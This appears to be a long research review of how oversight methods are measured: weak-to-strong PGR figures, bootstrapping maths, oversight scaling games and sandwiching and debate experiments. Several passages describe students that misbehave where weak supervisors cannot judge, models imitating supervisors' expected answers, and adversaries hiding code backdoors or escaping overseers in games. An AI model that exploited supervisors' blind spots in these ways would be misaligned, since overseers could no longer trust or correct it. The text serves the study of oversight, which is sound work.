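### Below zero, above 100% and undefined

Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, used open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters that were close to each other in ability, and their results show how strangely PGR behaves when the gap is small. Their remedy for bad labels is to ask the supervisor each question in several versions and train only on the half where its answers vary least. The table has some of their results, and one from Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*

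| Supervisor, student and test | Floor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, moral judgements | 79.0% | 60.5% | 86.5% | −244% |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, school maths | 11.6% | 9.2% | 12.6% | −243% |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, everyday inference | 89.4% | 86.6% | 89.1% | Undefined |
| The same, with filtered labels | 89.4% | 90.0% | 89.1% | Undefined |
| DeepSeek 7B, DeepSeek 67B, competition maths | 11.4% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 127% |

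The top two rows have almost the same PGR, but the student lost 18.5 points by learning from its supervisor in one and 2.4 points in the other.

In the next two rows the supervisor is slightly better than the ceiling model, so there is no gap to recover. Guo and Yang call PGR invalid there and leave the cells blank. This is the right choice, because the formula would give about +930% to the student that did worse than both other models and −200% to the student that beat them both.

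The 127% in the last row comes from a two-stage method. Shi and colleagues sample ten answers to each question from the supervisor and train the student on the questions where most of the answers agree. The student then answers the remaining questions. The researchers add its consistent answers to the training data and train the large model again from the start. They tested two model families on two sets of maths problems, and PGR exceeded 100% in three of the four cases.

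This student has a PGR of 127% but still gets nearly four in five problems wrong. The reported scores imply a ceiling of 19.6%, so on a test of 500 problems the student solved 109 and the ceiling model solved 98. A difference of 11 problems could be due to chance. The published figures are also the highest across several filtering thresholds, which tends to inflate them.

A student might still really pass the ceiling for two reasons. One is that the ceiling was too low. Shi and colleagues used ready-made chat models as supervisors, which their developers had already trained to explain their reasoning. The student learned from these models' step-by-step answers, while the ceiling model learned from the reference solutions in the datasets, so the student may have had better training material.

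The supervisor may also have learned things that the student hasn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much two models' mistakes overlap, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Across 12 pairs of models, students gained more on tasks where their mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's. If the supervisor is right on some questions that the ceiling model gets wrong, a student that combines what both have learned could outperform the ceiling model.

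This complicates the original interpretation of PGR as the share of the strong model's own knowledge that the labels drew out. If students also learn new things from their supervisors, part of the measured gain comes from teaching. A human supervisor might well teach a superhuman model something too, but nobody could rely on this for questions people can't answer.

### Accuracy and intent

PGR counts correct answers, whatever the reason for them. A student that answers accurately because it is honest gets the same PGR as one that answers accurately only while someone is checking. Several of the 22 datasets concern ethics, but they test whether a model can predict which moral judgements are labelled correct, which it may be able to do without acting on any of them.

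Burns and colleagues want to draw out a capable model's answers to questions such as whether a piece of code contains a backdoor or whether an action would endanger people. Researchers could then consult those answers or use them as the reward for training another system. Accuracy is the right thing to measure for this purpose, but Burns and colleagues don't claim that a high PGR makes a model aligned.

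The plan depends on assumptions that the experiments don't test. One is that base models will be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so won't be deceptive from the start. Another is that the answers will stay accurate when a second model is trained to score well on them. The team lists both and says it doesn't take them to be valid by default. It also left out the reinforcement learning step, so the reward modelling results only measure how well a student predicts a fixed set of preferences.

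The team also names two "disanalogies", ways in which its setup may be easier than the real problem. The first is imitation. A superhuman model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, and could learn to give the answer its supervisors expect. The large models in the experiment had never had to predict what a smaller model would say.

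To see how much this matters, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's answer. With plain training, average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to 4.6% (with an error of more than 10 points either way), although a few tasks still showed a real gain.

The type of error matters as well as the number of errors. In a simplified experiment with SciQ questions, the team gave students labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of mistakes. When the mistakes were random, students did much better than their labels because the mistakes had no pattern to learn. When the student could reproduce the supervisor's reasoning exactly, the student hardly improved on the supervisor. Human mistakes are often systematic, so these results make the objection look stronger.

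The other disanalogy is pretraining leakage. The large models' pretraining data probably included questions much like those in the tests, along with good human answers, which may have made the knowledge unusually easy to elicit. A future model's pretraining data won't include superhuman answers, because nobody will have written them.

The team gave a better reply to the leakage objection by repeating the experiment with DINO image models, which had learned from pictures without labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 classifier that was right on 56.6% of the test images. One DINO model reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and a stronger one reached 64.2% against 74.9%, which gives PGRs of 58% and 42%. So leakage isn't necessary for the effect. It may still have inflated the language results, and the low scores on Wen and colleagues' memorisation-resistant tests are consistent with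 that, though those tests differ in other ways too.

The team acknowledges that both disanalogies would make the published figures too optimistic, but argues that the setup still captures some key difficulties of the real problem and lets researchers start work on them now. It also suggests having third-grade children supervise today's strongest models, as a check that would bring the experiment closer to its target.

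Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked in *Super(ficial)-alignment* whether a student model might behave well in cases its supervisor can judge and badly in cases the supervisor can't. Their students learned from a weak supervisor to pick the less harmful of two replies. The researchers then added a conflicting goal, either by rewarding harmful choices directly or by also training the student to be helpful.

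Their "deception score" covers the questions that a student got right without the conflicting goal and wrong with it. It is the share of these questions on which a strong model trained on correct labels was confident of the right answer and the supervisor was not. In the reward modelling experiments, the scores were around 20% or higher, and some were above 50%. Many of these students still beat their supervisors overall, so a student can have a positive PGR and still fail in new ways that its supervisor would have trouble noticing.

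"Deception" is a strong word for this pattern, because errors would concentrate where the supervisor is unsure even if the student did not model what its supervisor knows. The supervisor's labels there are close to 50% and do little to counter a competing goal. The pattern persisted when the labels showed only which reply the supervisor preferred, but those preferences are also less reliable on questions outside the supervisor's knowledge. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern without a conflicting goal, and they call that result ambiguous because wrong labels alone could have produced it.

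## Does the recovered share hold up as models grow and the gap widens?

Future supervisors will probably face wider gaps than those in today's experiments, so the trend in PGR matters as much as any single value. Burns and colleagues tested many pairs of models and found that the trend differed across three kinds of task.

On the language datasets, PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. On chess puzzles, PGR also rose with supervisor size, but with the same supervisor, it fell as the student grew. The student's accuracy levelled off and may have dropped slightly. On reward modelling, PGR stayed low (usually around 10%) even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in compute.

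The students' mistakes may help explain the language result. Larger students agreed with their supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to reproduce them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when there is little training data. That condition could matter, because with unlimited data a student that just fits its labels should learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly.

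### A steady percentage of a growing gap

Suppose PGR does hold steady as models grow. If the gap is *G* and PGR is *p*, the part that remains is

$$\text{shortfall} = (1-p)\,G$$

At a PGR of 80%, a 10-point gap leaves a shortfall of 2 points and a 50-point gap leaves 10. If people are the supervisors, the floor hardly moves while each generation of models raises the ceiling, so the gap widens and, at a fixed PGR, the shortfall grows in proportion. Keeping the shortfall at 2 points would require a PGR of 96% for a 50-point gap and 98% for a 100-point gap.

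The unrecovered part of the gap can grow even when PGR rises. If PGR rises from 20% to 50% while the gap widens from 10 points to 20, the unrecovered part grows from 8 points to 10.

Accuracy is a poor scale for tracking the recovered share over many model generations, because it stops at 100%. Once both models are nearly perfect on a test, the measured gap shrinks, however much they differ on harder work. The gap should therefore be measured on a scale with no upper limit, such as the Elo ratings used in chess.

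### Training in steps

An old idea in alignment, called bootstrapping, is to avoid wide gaps. People would align a model slightly more capable than themselves, use it to align a slightly more capable one, and so on.

Suppose each model's ceiling is *d* points above the previous model's, and the current model falls short of its own ceiling by *e*. It now supervises the next model. The gap between them is *e* + *d*, because the new ceiling is *d* points higher and the supervisor was already *e* points short of the old one. If the student recovers a share *p* of this gap, its own shortfall is

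$$e' = (1-p)(e+d)$$

The shortfall stops changing when *e'* equals *e*, which happens at

$$e^{*} = \frac{1-p}{p}\,d$$

The shortfall settles at *d*, one step's worth of capability, if PGR is 50% at every step, and at 4*d* if PGR is 20%. If the first supervisor has no shortfall, the shortfall after *n* steps is *e*\* multiplied by 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table compares this with the shortfall from a single jump over the same distance, both in units of *d*.

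| Steps | Single jump, PGR 20% | Chain, PGR 20% per step | Overall PGR of that chain | Chain, PGR 50% per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 35% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 64% | 1.0 |
| 30 | 24.0 | 4.0 | 87% | 1.0 |

The overall PGR is the share recovered of the gap between the first supervisor's score and the last model's ceiling. It rises from 20% to 87% while the shortfall gets five times larger, because the total gap grows faster than the shortfall. A developer who reported only the overall figure would seem to be making excellent progress.

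The derivation assumes that steps are equal and, more importantly, that PGR is the same at every step. When the shortfall has settled at 4*d*, each student's supervisor is 5*d* below the student's ceiling. A method that recovers 20% of a gap of size *d* must therefore also recover 20% of a gap five times as wide for the shortfall to stay at 4*d*. On chess, PGR fell as the gap widened.

The assumption also fails for very small steps. If *d* is zero, the formula implies that a model can remove its shortfall by repeatedly training fresh copies of itself on its own labels. EleutherAI's relabelling experiment came close to this setup and produced no consistent improvement.

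Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping on chess with a three-step chain that used two intermediate models. Bootstrapping improved PGR, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas with a single jump it had levelled off. The improvement is in the direction the formula predicts, but three steps are too few to show whether the shortfall settles. At a PGR of 20%, the shortfall would have reached only about half of its final value after three steps.

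The formula fits preliminary tests on the other tasks less well. It predicts a benefit whenever the same PGR applies at every step, but bootstrapping brought only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling. At 10% per step, three equal steps should recover 19% of the whole gap. If the reward modelling chain recovered only the 10% that a single jump does, its second and third steps must have recovered about 4% each. This rough estimate suggests that a model trained on weak labels makes a worse supervisor than one trained on correct labels, perhaps because it passes on its own supervisor's mistakes.

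If PGR falls at each step, the shortfall may never level off. For example, if successive steps recover 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of their gaps, the shortfall grows by half of *d* at every step, while the overall PGR stays at 50%. To keep the shortfall from growing, each step has to recover at least *d* points, whatever percentage of its gap that is.

### When a student can beat its teacher

Theorists have tried to work out when a student should outperform its supervisor at all. The main theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* turns the link between misfit and gain into an inequality. With misfit and errors both measured as average squared differences, it states that

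$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

The proof is geometric and requires the functions the student could learn to form a convex set, meaning that a blend of any two of them is also in the set. The set is convex when training changes only a model's last linear layer. Training picks the function in the set closest to the supervisor's labels. If the true function is also in the set, the supervisor, the student and the truth form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

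Since the strong model can represent the truth here, the ceiling has zero error, and PGR is at least the misfit divided by the supervisor's error. If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.06, the student's error is at most 0.04, and it recovers at least 60% of the gap. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It also replaces the convexity assumption with blends of several strong models, but this adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows.

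Under the theorem's assumptions, a student cannot do worse than its supervisor. Real students sometimes do, so the assumptions must fail in those cases. A version of the theorem for finite data, in which the strong model can only approximate the truth, adds error terms that could cancel the gain.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, explain how a student can improve even when its supervisor is capable enough for the task. They study errors that come from noise in the supervisor's training labels. Each model represents the task with a limited number of internal features, its intrinsic dimension. Write *d_w* for the weak model's dimension, *d_s* for the strong model's and *d_o* for the overlap between them. If the supervisor learned from *n* noisy labels and the student learns from *N* labels by the supervisor, the part of the student's error due to noise is proportional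 to

$$\frac{d_o}{n} + \frac{d_s}{N}\cdot\frac{d_w - d_o}{n}$$

The supervisor's noise is proportional to *d_w*/*n*. The student inherits the noise in the features that both models share and averages out much of the rest. In the paper's example, the task is to recognise a car's brand. If the supervisor uses the car's shape and the student uses the logo, the supervisor's mistakes act like random noise for the student.

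Suppose the weak model has 100 relevant features, the strong model has 20 and the overlap is 10. With 200 labels from the supervisor, the student has 19% as much of this error as the supervisor. Unlimited labels would reduce that only to 10%, because of the overlap. This fits the results of Goel and colleagues on overlapping mistakes.

### Limits from simple networks

A random-feature network has two layers. Training changes only the second and leaves the first at its random starting values, which makes the network simple enough to analyse exactly or almost exactly. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a narrow teacher that has learned the truth as well as its width allows, and an infinitely wide student that learns only from the teacher.

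On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the student's error can't be lower than the square of the teacher's. With a teacher error of 0.1, the best possible student error is 0.01. The wide network could fit the truth exactly, so the ceiling has zero error and PGR is at most 1 minus the teacher's error. In this model, even a perfect method therefore recovers a smaller share of the gap when the teacher is weaker. The maximum is 90% for a teacher error of 0.1 and 50% for a teacher error of 0.5.

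The student gets near the limit only if training stops at the right time. It learns the simpler parts of the teacher's function first and the teacher's errors later. If training continues indefinitely, the student reproduces the teacher. When the true function has several parts of different complexity, no single stopping time may suit them all. In one of the paper's examples, the best student's error scales as the teacher's error to the power 5/3 instead of 2. If the teacher is too narrow to represent some part of the truth, the student can't recover that part.

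These results hold for a mathematical approximation of the networks. Oliveira and Paquette found that it closely matches simulations, but they don't give a full proof. A more important limitation, at least for language models, is that the student in this theory starts with nothing learned about the task, whereas a pretrained student may already have learned things its supervisor can't represent.

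Burns and colleagues found that stopping each student at its best point raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling, and by about 15 points on language tasks compared with the end of training. They don't count this as a valid method, because finding the best point required correct labels.

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can beat its teacher without early stopping and without being larger than the teacher. In their first case, both are linear models of the same size, trained to completion. The student trains on fewer teacher-labelled examples than it has parameters, so it can keep only part of what the teacher learned, and it tends to keep the directions in which the data vary most.

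If the truth lies mostly in those directions and the teacher's errors lie elsewhere, the student loses more error than signal. With too few examples, the student loses too much of the signal. Once it has as many examples as parameters, it copies the teacher exactly. The student also gains nothing if the data vary equally in all directions, because it then loses signal and error at the same rate.

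In the second case, the student has more random features than the teacher. How much of the teacher's error the student copies then depends on whichever is scarcer, labelled examples or student features. If both are plentiful, the student reproduces the teacher and PGR is zero.

This is discouraging for scaling, since developers tend to increase model size and data together. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to an earlier study of language models in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even though the student was still much larger. But their student models use no regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* analyses networks with such a penalty and finds that learning from a weak teacher can make error fall faster with scale. So in theory, PGR could rise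 or fall as models grow, depending on how the student is trained.

### Unfamiliar data

Wider gaps will probably bring another difficulty, because people supervising superhuman models will often have to judge unfamiliar work. In most of these experiments, the supervisor labels data much like the data it learned from.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* reports that students did worse than their supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted photograph. The photographs came from ImageNet-C, which was built from the same kinds of pictures that the supervisor had learned from. On the other eight kinds of corruption, PGR was positive but rarely as high as on ordinary photographs.

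The study's remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. Supervisors that differed only in their random starting values varied much more in accuracy on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, so it helps to know which ones to trust. RAVEN first trains the student on examples where all the supervisors agree. It then adjusts each supervisor's weight as it trains the student further. In most cases the most accurate supervisor ended up with the largest weight, although the student was never given ground-truth labels.

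RAVEN improved on the best alternative by 55% in image classification, 57% in text classification and 33% in a test with human preferences. But it needs at least one supervisor that can handle the new data. If all the supervisors make the same mistake, the student will learn it in the first stage of training.

### How oversight success changes with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study supervision as a contest between an overseer and a stronger adversary. They had language models play four games against each other in both roles, and gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as adversary. The overseer's chance of winning is

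$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_A - E_O)/400}}$$

where *E_O* is the overseer's rating and *E_A* is the adversary's. They then fitted lines to show how these ratings change with a model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between chatbots' answers. A general gap of 400 points means that the stronger model would be expected to win about 91% of votes.

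| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of higher general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | Both improve, adversaries faster | 10.0% |
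| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseers improve, adversaries hardly change | 9.4% |

The debate figure is much higher than the others, but a judge would get 50% by guessing. Success rates fall further as the gap grows, and the rate for debate levels off at about 50%.

The percentages are estimates, not results from actual 400-point contests. Engels and colleagues assume that the fitted lines continue and that people can divide the gap into steps, with each trusted model overseeing a somewhat stronger one. For each game, they choose the number of steps, up to 20, that gives the best chance of success. In the three games where overseers gain more from general ability, the best number of steps increases as the gap widens. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a limited range of gaps, and a single step is better for gaps above that range.

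Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Five steps with a 90% chance each give an overall chance of 59%. This is much harsher than the bootstrapping formula, in which each student repairs part of the shortfall it inherits. The bootstrapping formula may be reasonable for ordinary inaccuracy, but multiplication is closer to the truth if one of the models in the chain is working against its overseer. Multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps might not be.

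The games are simple, and the adversaries behaved badly because they were prompted to. In Backdoor Code, more capable adversaries won more often because more of their flawed programs worked as intended, not because they hid the flaws better. The steep line for adversaries may therefore reflect coding skill more than skill at deception.

Later work has mostly tested debate. A judge who does well after a debate may have known the answer beforehand, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measures each judge's accuracy before and after, with the same debater throughout. Debate helped people but not weaker models, so a small model may be a poor stand-in for a human supervisor. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about weak judges when they reward stronger models.

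In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) instead used a lie detector to pick out a model's suspicious responses for expensive review, and they report favourable scaling to larger models. None of these studies repeats the four games, so the estimates for a 400-point gap still depend on models from early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

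## How far can non-experts with AI help close the gap to experts?

In weak-to-strong experiments, a small model usually stands in for the human supervisor. In sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021, the supervisors are human non-experts who try to get expert-quality work out of a model that outperforms them.

### Roles and rules

One of Cotra's examples is a model that writes short computer programs. Software engineers first train it with their own demonstrations and feedback, which shows how well it can do under good supervision. People who can't code then try to get the model to perform as well. They can split the problem among many people, have AI explain technical terms, or have the model justify its choices in simpler language. They can't ask the engineers for help, and Bowman and colleagues also forbid using anything the experts have already written.

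The non-experts decide for themselves when the model is good enough. The experts examine its work only after that decision, and compare it with the work of a model they have supervised themselves. If the non-experts' model falls short, the researchers revise the method and start again. Leaving the decision to the non-experts is important because people supervising a superhuman model would have to make it too.

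### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues were the first to try this, using a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant and two sets of four-choice questions. MMLU contains exam questions from high school to professional level, and QuALITY contains questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. For each set, five hired participants answered 100 questions with the assistant and then 100 others without it.

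This was easier than a full sandwiching experiment. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and they saw the correct answer after each question, so they didn't have to work out for themselves whether their approach was reliable. (They seem to have learned little from this feedback, since accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.)

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
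|---|---|---|
| Unaided person | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four assisted people, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts | 90% | 93.5% |

The expert figures come from earlier publications. The QuALITY figure is the score of a team that read the stories without a time limit. The MMLU figure is only an estimate of how a committee of experts would do.

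These scores give very different fractions for a single assisted person, depending on the floor and the ceiling:

| Floor and ceiling | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided person to experts | 55% | 63% |
| Model asked directly to experts | 55% | 51% |
| Best-prompted model to experts | 40% | 37% |
| Unaided person to a perfect score | 43% | 55% |
| Best-prompted model to a perfect score | 28% | 30% |

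The fraction measures how much the model helps people if the floor is the unaided person's score, and how much people add to the model if the floor is the model's score alone. The second measure is closer to a supervisor's purpose. The model's score with the best prompt is a stricter floor, because a developer could get that score without hiring anyone.

A vote among assisted people should be compared with a vote among unaided people. Four unaided people voting on MMLU scored 66%, and measured from that baseline, the assisted vote closed 50% of the gap to experts. Measured from the score of a single unaided person, it would have closed 63%, but part of that gain comes from voting rather than from AI.

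All these percentages are imprecise. With 100 questions per condition, each human score has a standard error of roughly 2 to 5 points, depending on how often participants missed the same questions. The 55% for MMLU therefore has a standard error of about 8 to 15 percentage points, even if the expert estimate is exactly right.

The results also exclude one participant from each group. Without help, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other scored 89% on QuALITY. Both beat the model, so they weren't non-experts in the sense the design requires. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. The exclusion is defensible, but it removes the people the assistant was least likely to help.

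### Debate and consultancy

Debate is a more elaborate form of help than chatting with an assistant. Two copies of a model (or two human experts) argue for different answers, and a non-expert judge picks one. Researchers hope that each side will expose the other's false claims. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy represents the worst outcome of training on human ratings, which is a model that has learned only to sound right.

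In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human experts, most of them from New York University's debate team. The judges had not read the QuALITY stories, but the debaters could show them short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the correct answer from two options 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the two methods did equally well.

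*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) had more success with AI debaters. An AI judge reached 75.6% accuracy after debates, compared with 92.5% for an expert judge. Accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive, but more persuasive consultants lowered it.

Judges in these experiments lacked information, and those in two later studies often had mistaken opinions as well. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, judge factual claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the subject.

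| Experiment | Floor | After | Ceiling | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human debaters | 50% (chance) | 84% | 100% | 68% |
| Stories, human consultants | 50% (chance) | 74% | 100% | 48% |
| Stories, AI debaters and AI judge | 50% (chance) | 75.6% | 92.5% | 60% |
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 100% | 19% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 100% | −4% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 100% | 28% |
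| Science and technology, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 100% | −5% |
| Science and technology, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 100% | 36% |

A ceiling of 100% is reasonable for the human debates about stories, because the team used only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. In the last five rows, the ceiling is a perfect score on the answer key, and real experts might score lower.

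Chance is a fair floor for people who haven't read a story, but it would be misleading for the COVID-19 claims. Measured from chance (50%), consultancy would have closed 20% of the gap, even though people were slightly less accurate after speaking to the consultant. For the claims about science and technology, chance is a stricter floor because the judges started below it. Debate raised their accuracy to somewhat above chance, closing 15% of the gap between chance and a perfect score.

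The highest fractions come from tasks in which debaters can show the judge parts of a hidden text. Julian Michael acknowledged this limitation in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, noting that a DeepMind team had found no benefit on closed-book tasks such as MMLU when weaker models were the judges. Much of debate's success may therefore come from showing the judge relevant evidence, which is useful but doesn't help much when the judge can't understand it.

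### Deferring to the assistant

Debate also helped less than copying an AI model's answers would have. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, which served as weaker judges in the science and technology study, each got about 85% of the claims right before reading any debate. A person who started at 41.3% and copied either model would have closed about 74% of the gap, compared with 28% for debate.

So a high fraction may only mean that people accepted the answers of a model that is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggested that something like this happened in the 2022 experiment. They reanalysed the transcripts and found that participants were less accurate on MMLU when they sent the model more than one message. One would expect this if participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, gaining little from cross-examining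 it. The finding isn't proof, because people may also talk longer about harder questions.

A rough calculation shows how much deference could explain. Unaided participants got 57.2% of the MMLU questions right. If they knew some answers and guessed the others, they knew about 43% and got a quarter of the remaining 57% by luck. Suppose they keep the answers they know and accept the model's answer to everything else, and that the model is right 57.2% of the time there too:

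$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.76$$

The assisted participants actually scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, since the model probably does worse on questions that people find hard, and people can't tell exactly which questions they can answer correctly. But this strategy requires no ability to judge the model's work, and it could explain the whole result. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, less than the actual 76.8%. Participants in that task could check the model's claims by searching the story, and the reanalysis found no link between longer conversations and lower accuracy.

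Under this strategy, a better model raises the score even if supervision doesn't improve. If the model is right 90% of the time, the formula gives 94%, which closes 113% of the gap to the MMLU experts.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help little. They gave 192 people questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person got four questions, and the model's direct answer was wrong on exactly one of them. People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, which scored 75% on its own.

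The participants closed 36% of the gap between the unaided score and a perfect score. Copying the model's answer every time would have closed 44%. Using the model's score as the floor instead gives a fraction of −16%.

Among the 192 cases in which the model's direct answer was wrong, people got 72 right, or 38%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its responses, or both. People can therefore sometimes catch a model's mistakes, but this would be much harder if the model never contradicted itself.

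Motivation and time don't seem to solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 such questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. They scored 74%, or 73% if they also received research suggestions from the model. Ten others, who used only web search, also scored 73%. That group is too small for a firm comparison, but its two best members beat all 106 people with AI help.

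Deference is also common outside research on oversight. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that people chose the answer supported by a model's explanation 82% of the time. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, they were right 51% of the time and the model 52%.

Researchers can guard against this by using the accuracy of the model alone as a second floor and by reporting accuracy separately for questions that the model gets wrong, which can reveal benefits that don't show up in the average. When Recchia and colleagues showed people arguments for both answers before the conversation, overall accuracy didn't clearly improve, but people did better on the questions where the model was wrong. This is some evidence that debate helps, although the analysis was exploratory.

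How much debate appears to help also depends on the baseline. A consultant who is wrong half the time is a weak baseline, because real assistants usually do better. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight method than by consulting a modern frontier model that argued for its own preferred answer.

### Which expert?

The expert ceiling depends on who the experts are. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), AI models and human experts looked for errors in worked solutions. On difficult medical questions, a single clinician scored 0.548 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, where 1 means full agreement with labels based on several clinicians' views.

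Suppose non-experts score 0.40 on this task alone and 0.70 with AI help. They have closed 50% of the gap if the ceiling is the panel's labels and 203% if it is the single clinician's score. Researchers who can afford only one expert may therefore report that AI help more than closed the gap, when they would have found it only half closed using a panel.

Experts may also disagree with the rules they are supposed to apply. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model decided cases under nearly the same conditions as a group of human judges. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges, and its decisions closely resembled those of students. If the judges are the ceiling, every such departure from their decisions counts as an error, but the model and the students both score higher than the judges if the ceiling is precedent. Someone has to choose between these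 standards before computing the percentage, so the percentage can't show which is better.

### When the model overtakes the experts

Sandwiching needs tasks on which the model is worse than experts, and these are getting scarce. On the medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*, the best model scored 0.937 and the clinician scored 0.548. On Lojban, experts were clearly better than every model except OpenAI's o3, which roughly matched them. Stronger models have appeared since o3's release in 2025, so the experts' lead on Lojban has probably disappeared too.

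MMLU is also no longer suitable because repeating the 2022 experiment on the same questions with a current model would partly test the model's memory. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found signs that models had memorised many of the questions. Changing the questions' surface form lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7 percentage points, and by almost 20 in law.

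People who read debates in the 2026 study were still right only 57.6% of the time, though, which leaves a wide gap between their judgments and the answers the researchers already knew. Researchers can keep running such experiments as long as they have a reliable answer key, even with former experts in the non-expert role. For example, a clinician who is now worse than the model could try to supervise it, with a panel's verdict or the patient's later diagnosis as the ceiling.

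Several kinds of task still leave room in 2026:

- **Hidden information.** A person who hasn't read a story can't answer questions about it, however good AI gets, so researchers can make this gap as wide as they like. It tests whether the judge can get reliable information out of a debate, which is a narrower skill than supervising work one doesn't understand.
- **Long document searches.** US courts review millions of default judgments a year, which are rulings against people who didn't respond to a lawsuit. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that checks each case against the legal requirements and cites its evidence. For requirements that involve a lot of searching, it cut errors by up to 62%. That is a gap-closed fraction of 62% with a ceiling of no errors, although the tool is for expert users,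 so the room here is above the experts' unaided level.
- **Bad arguments for correct conclusions.** In one programming test in *FindTheFlaws*, the explanation reached the right verdict on a piece of code for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the flaw 40% of the time and human experts 26%. There is plenty of room for improvement, but experts agree so rarely on what the flaw is that they can't provide a dependable ceiling.

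The last of these is probably the most relevant to alignment, because a supervisor who checks only conclusions would miss the faulty reasoning.

### The case for testing people

Despite these faults, sandwiching shows things that experiments with small models can't, such as how people's own biases affect their supervision. The freelancers became more confident in wrong answers without anyone building in that tendency. A small model used as a supervisor also has biases, but they may differ from people's.

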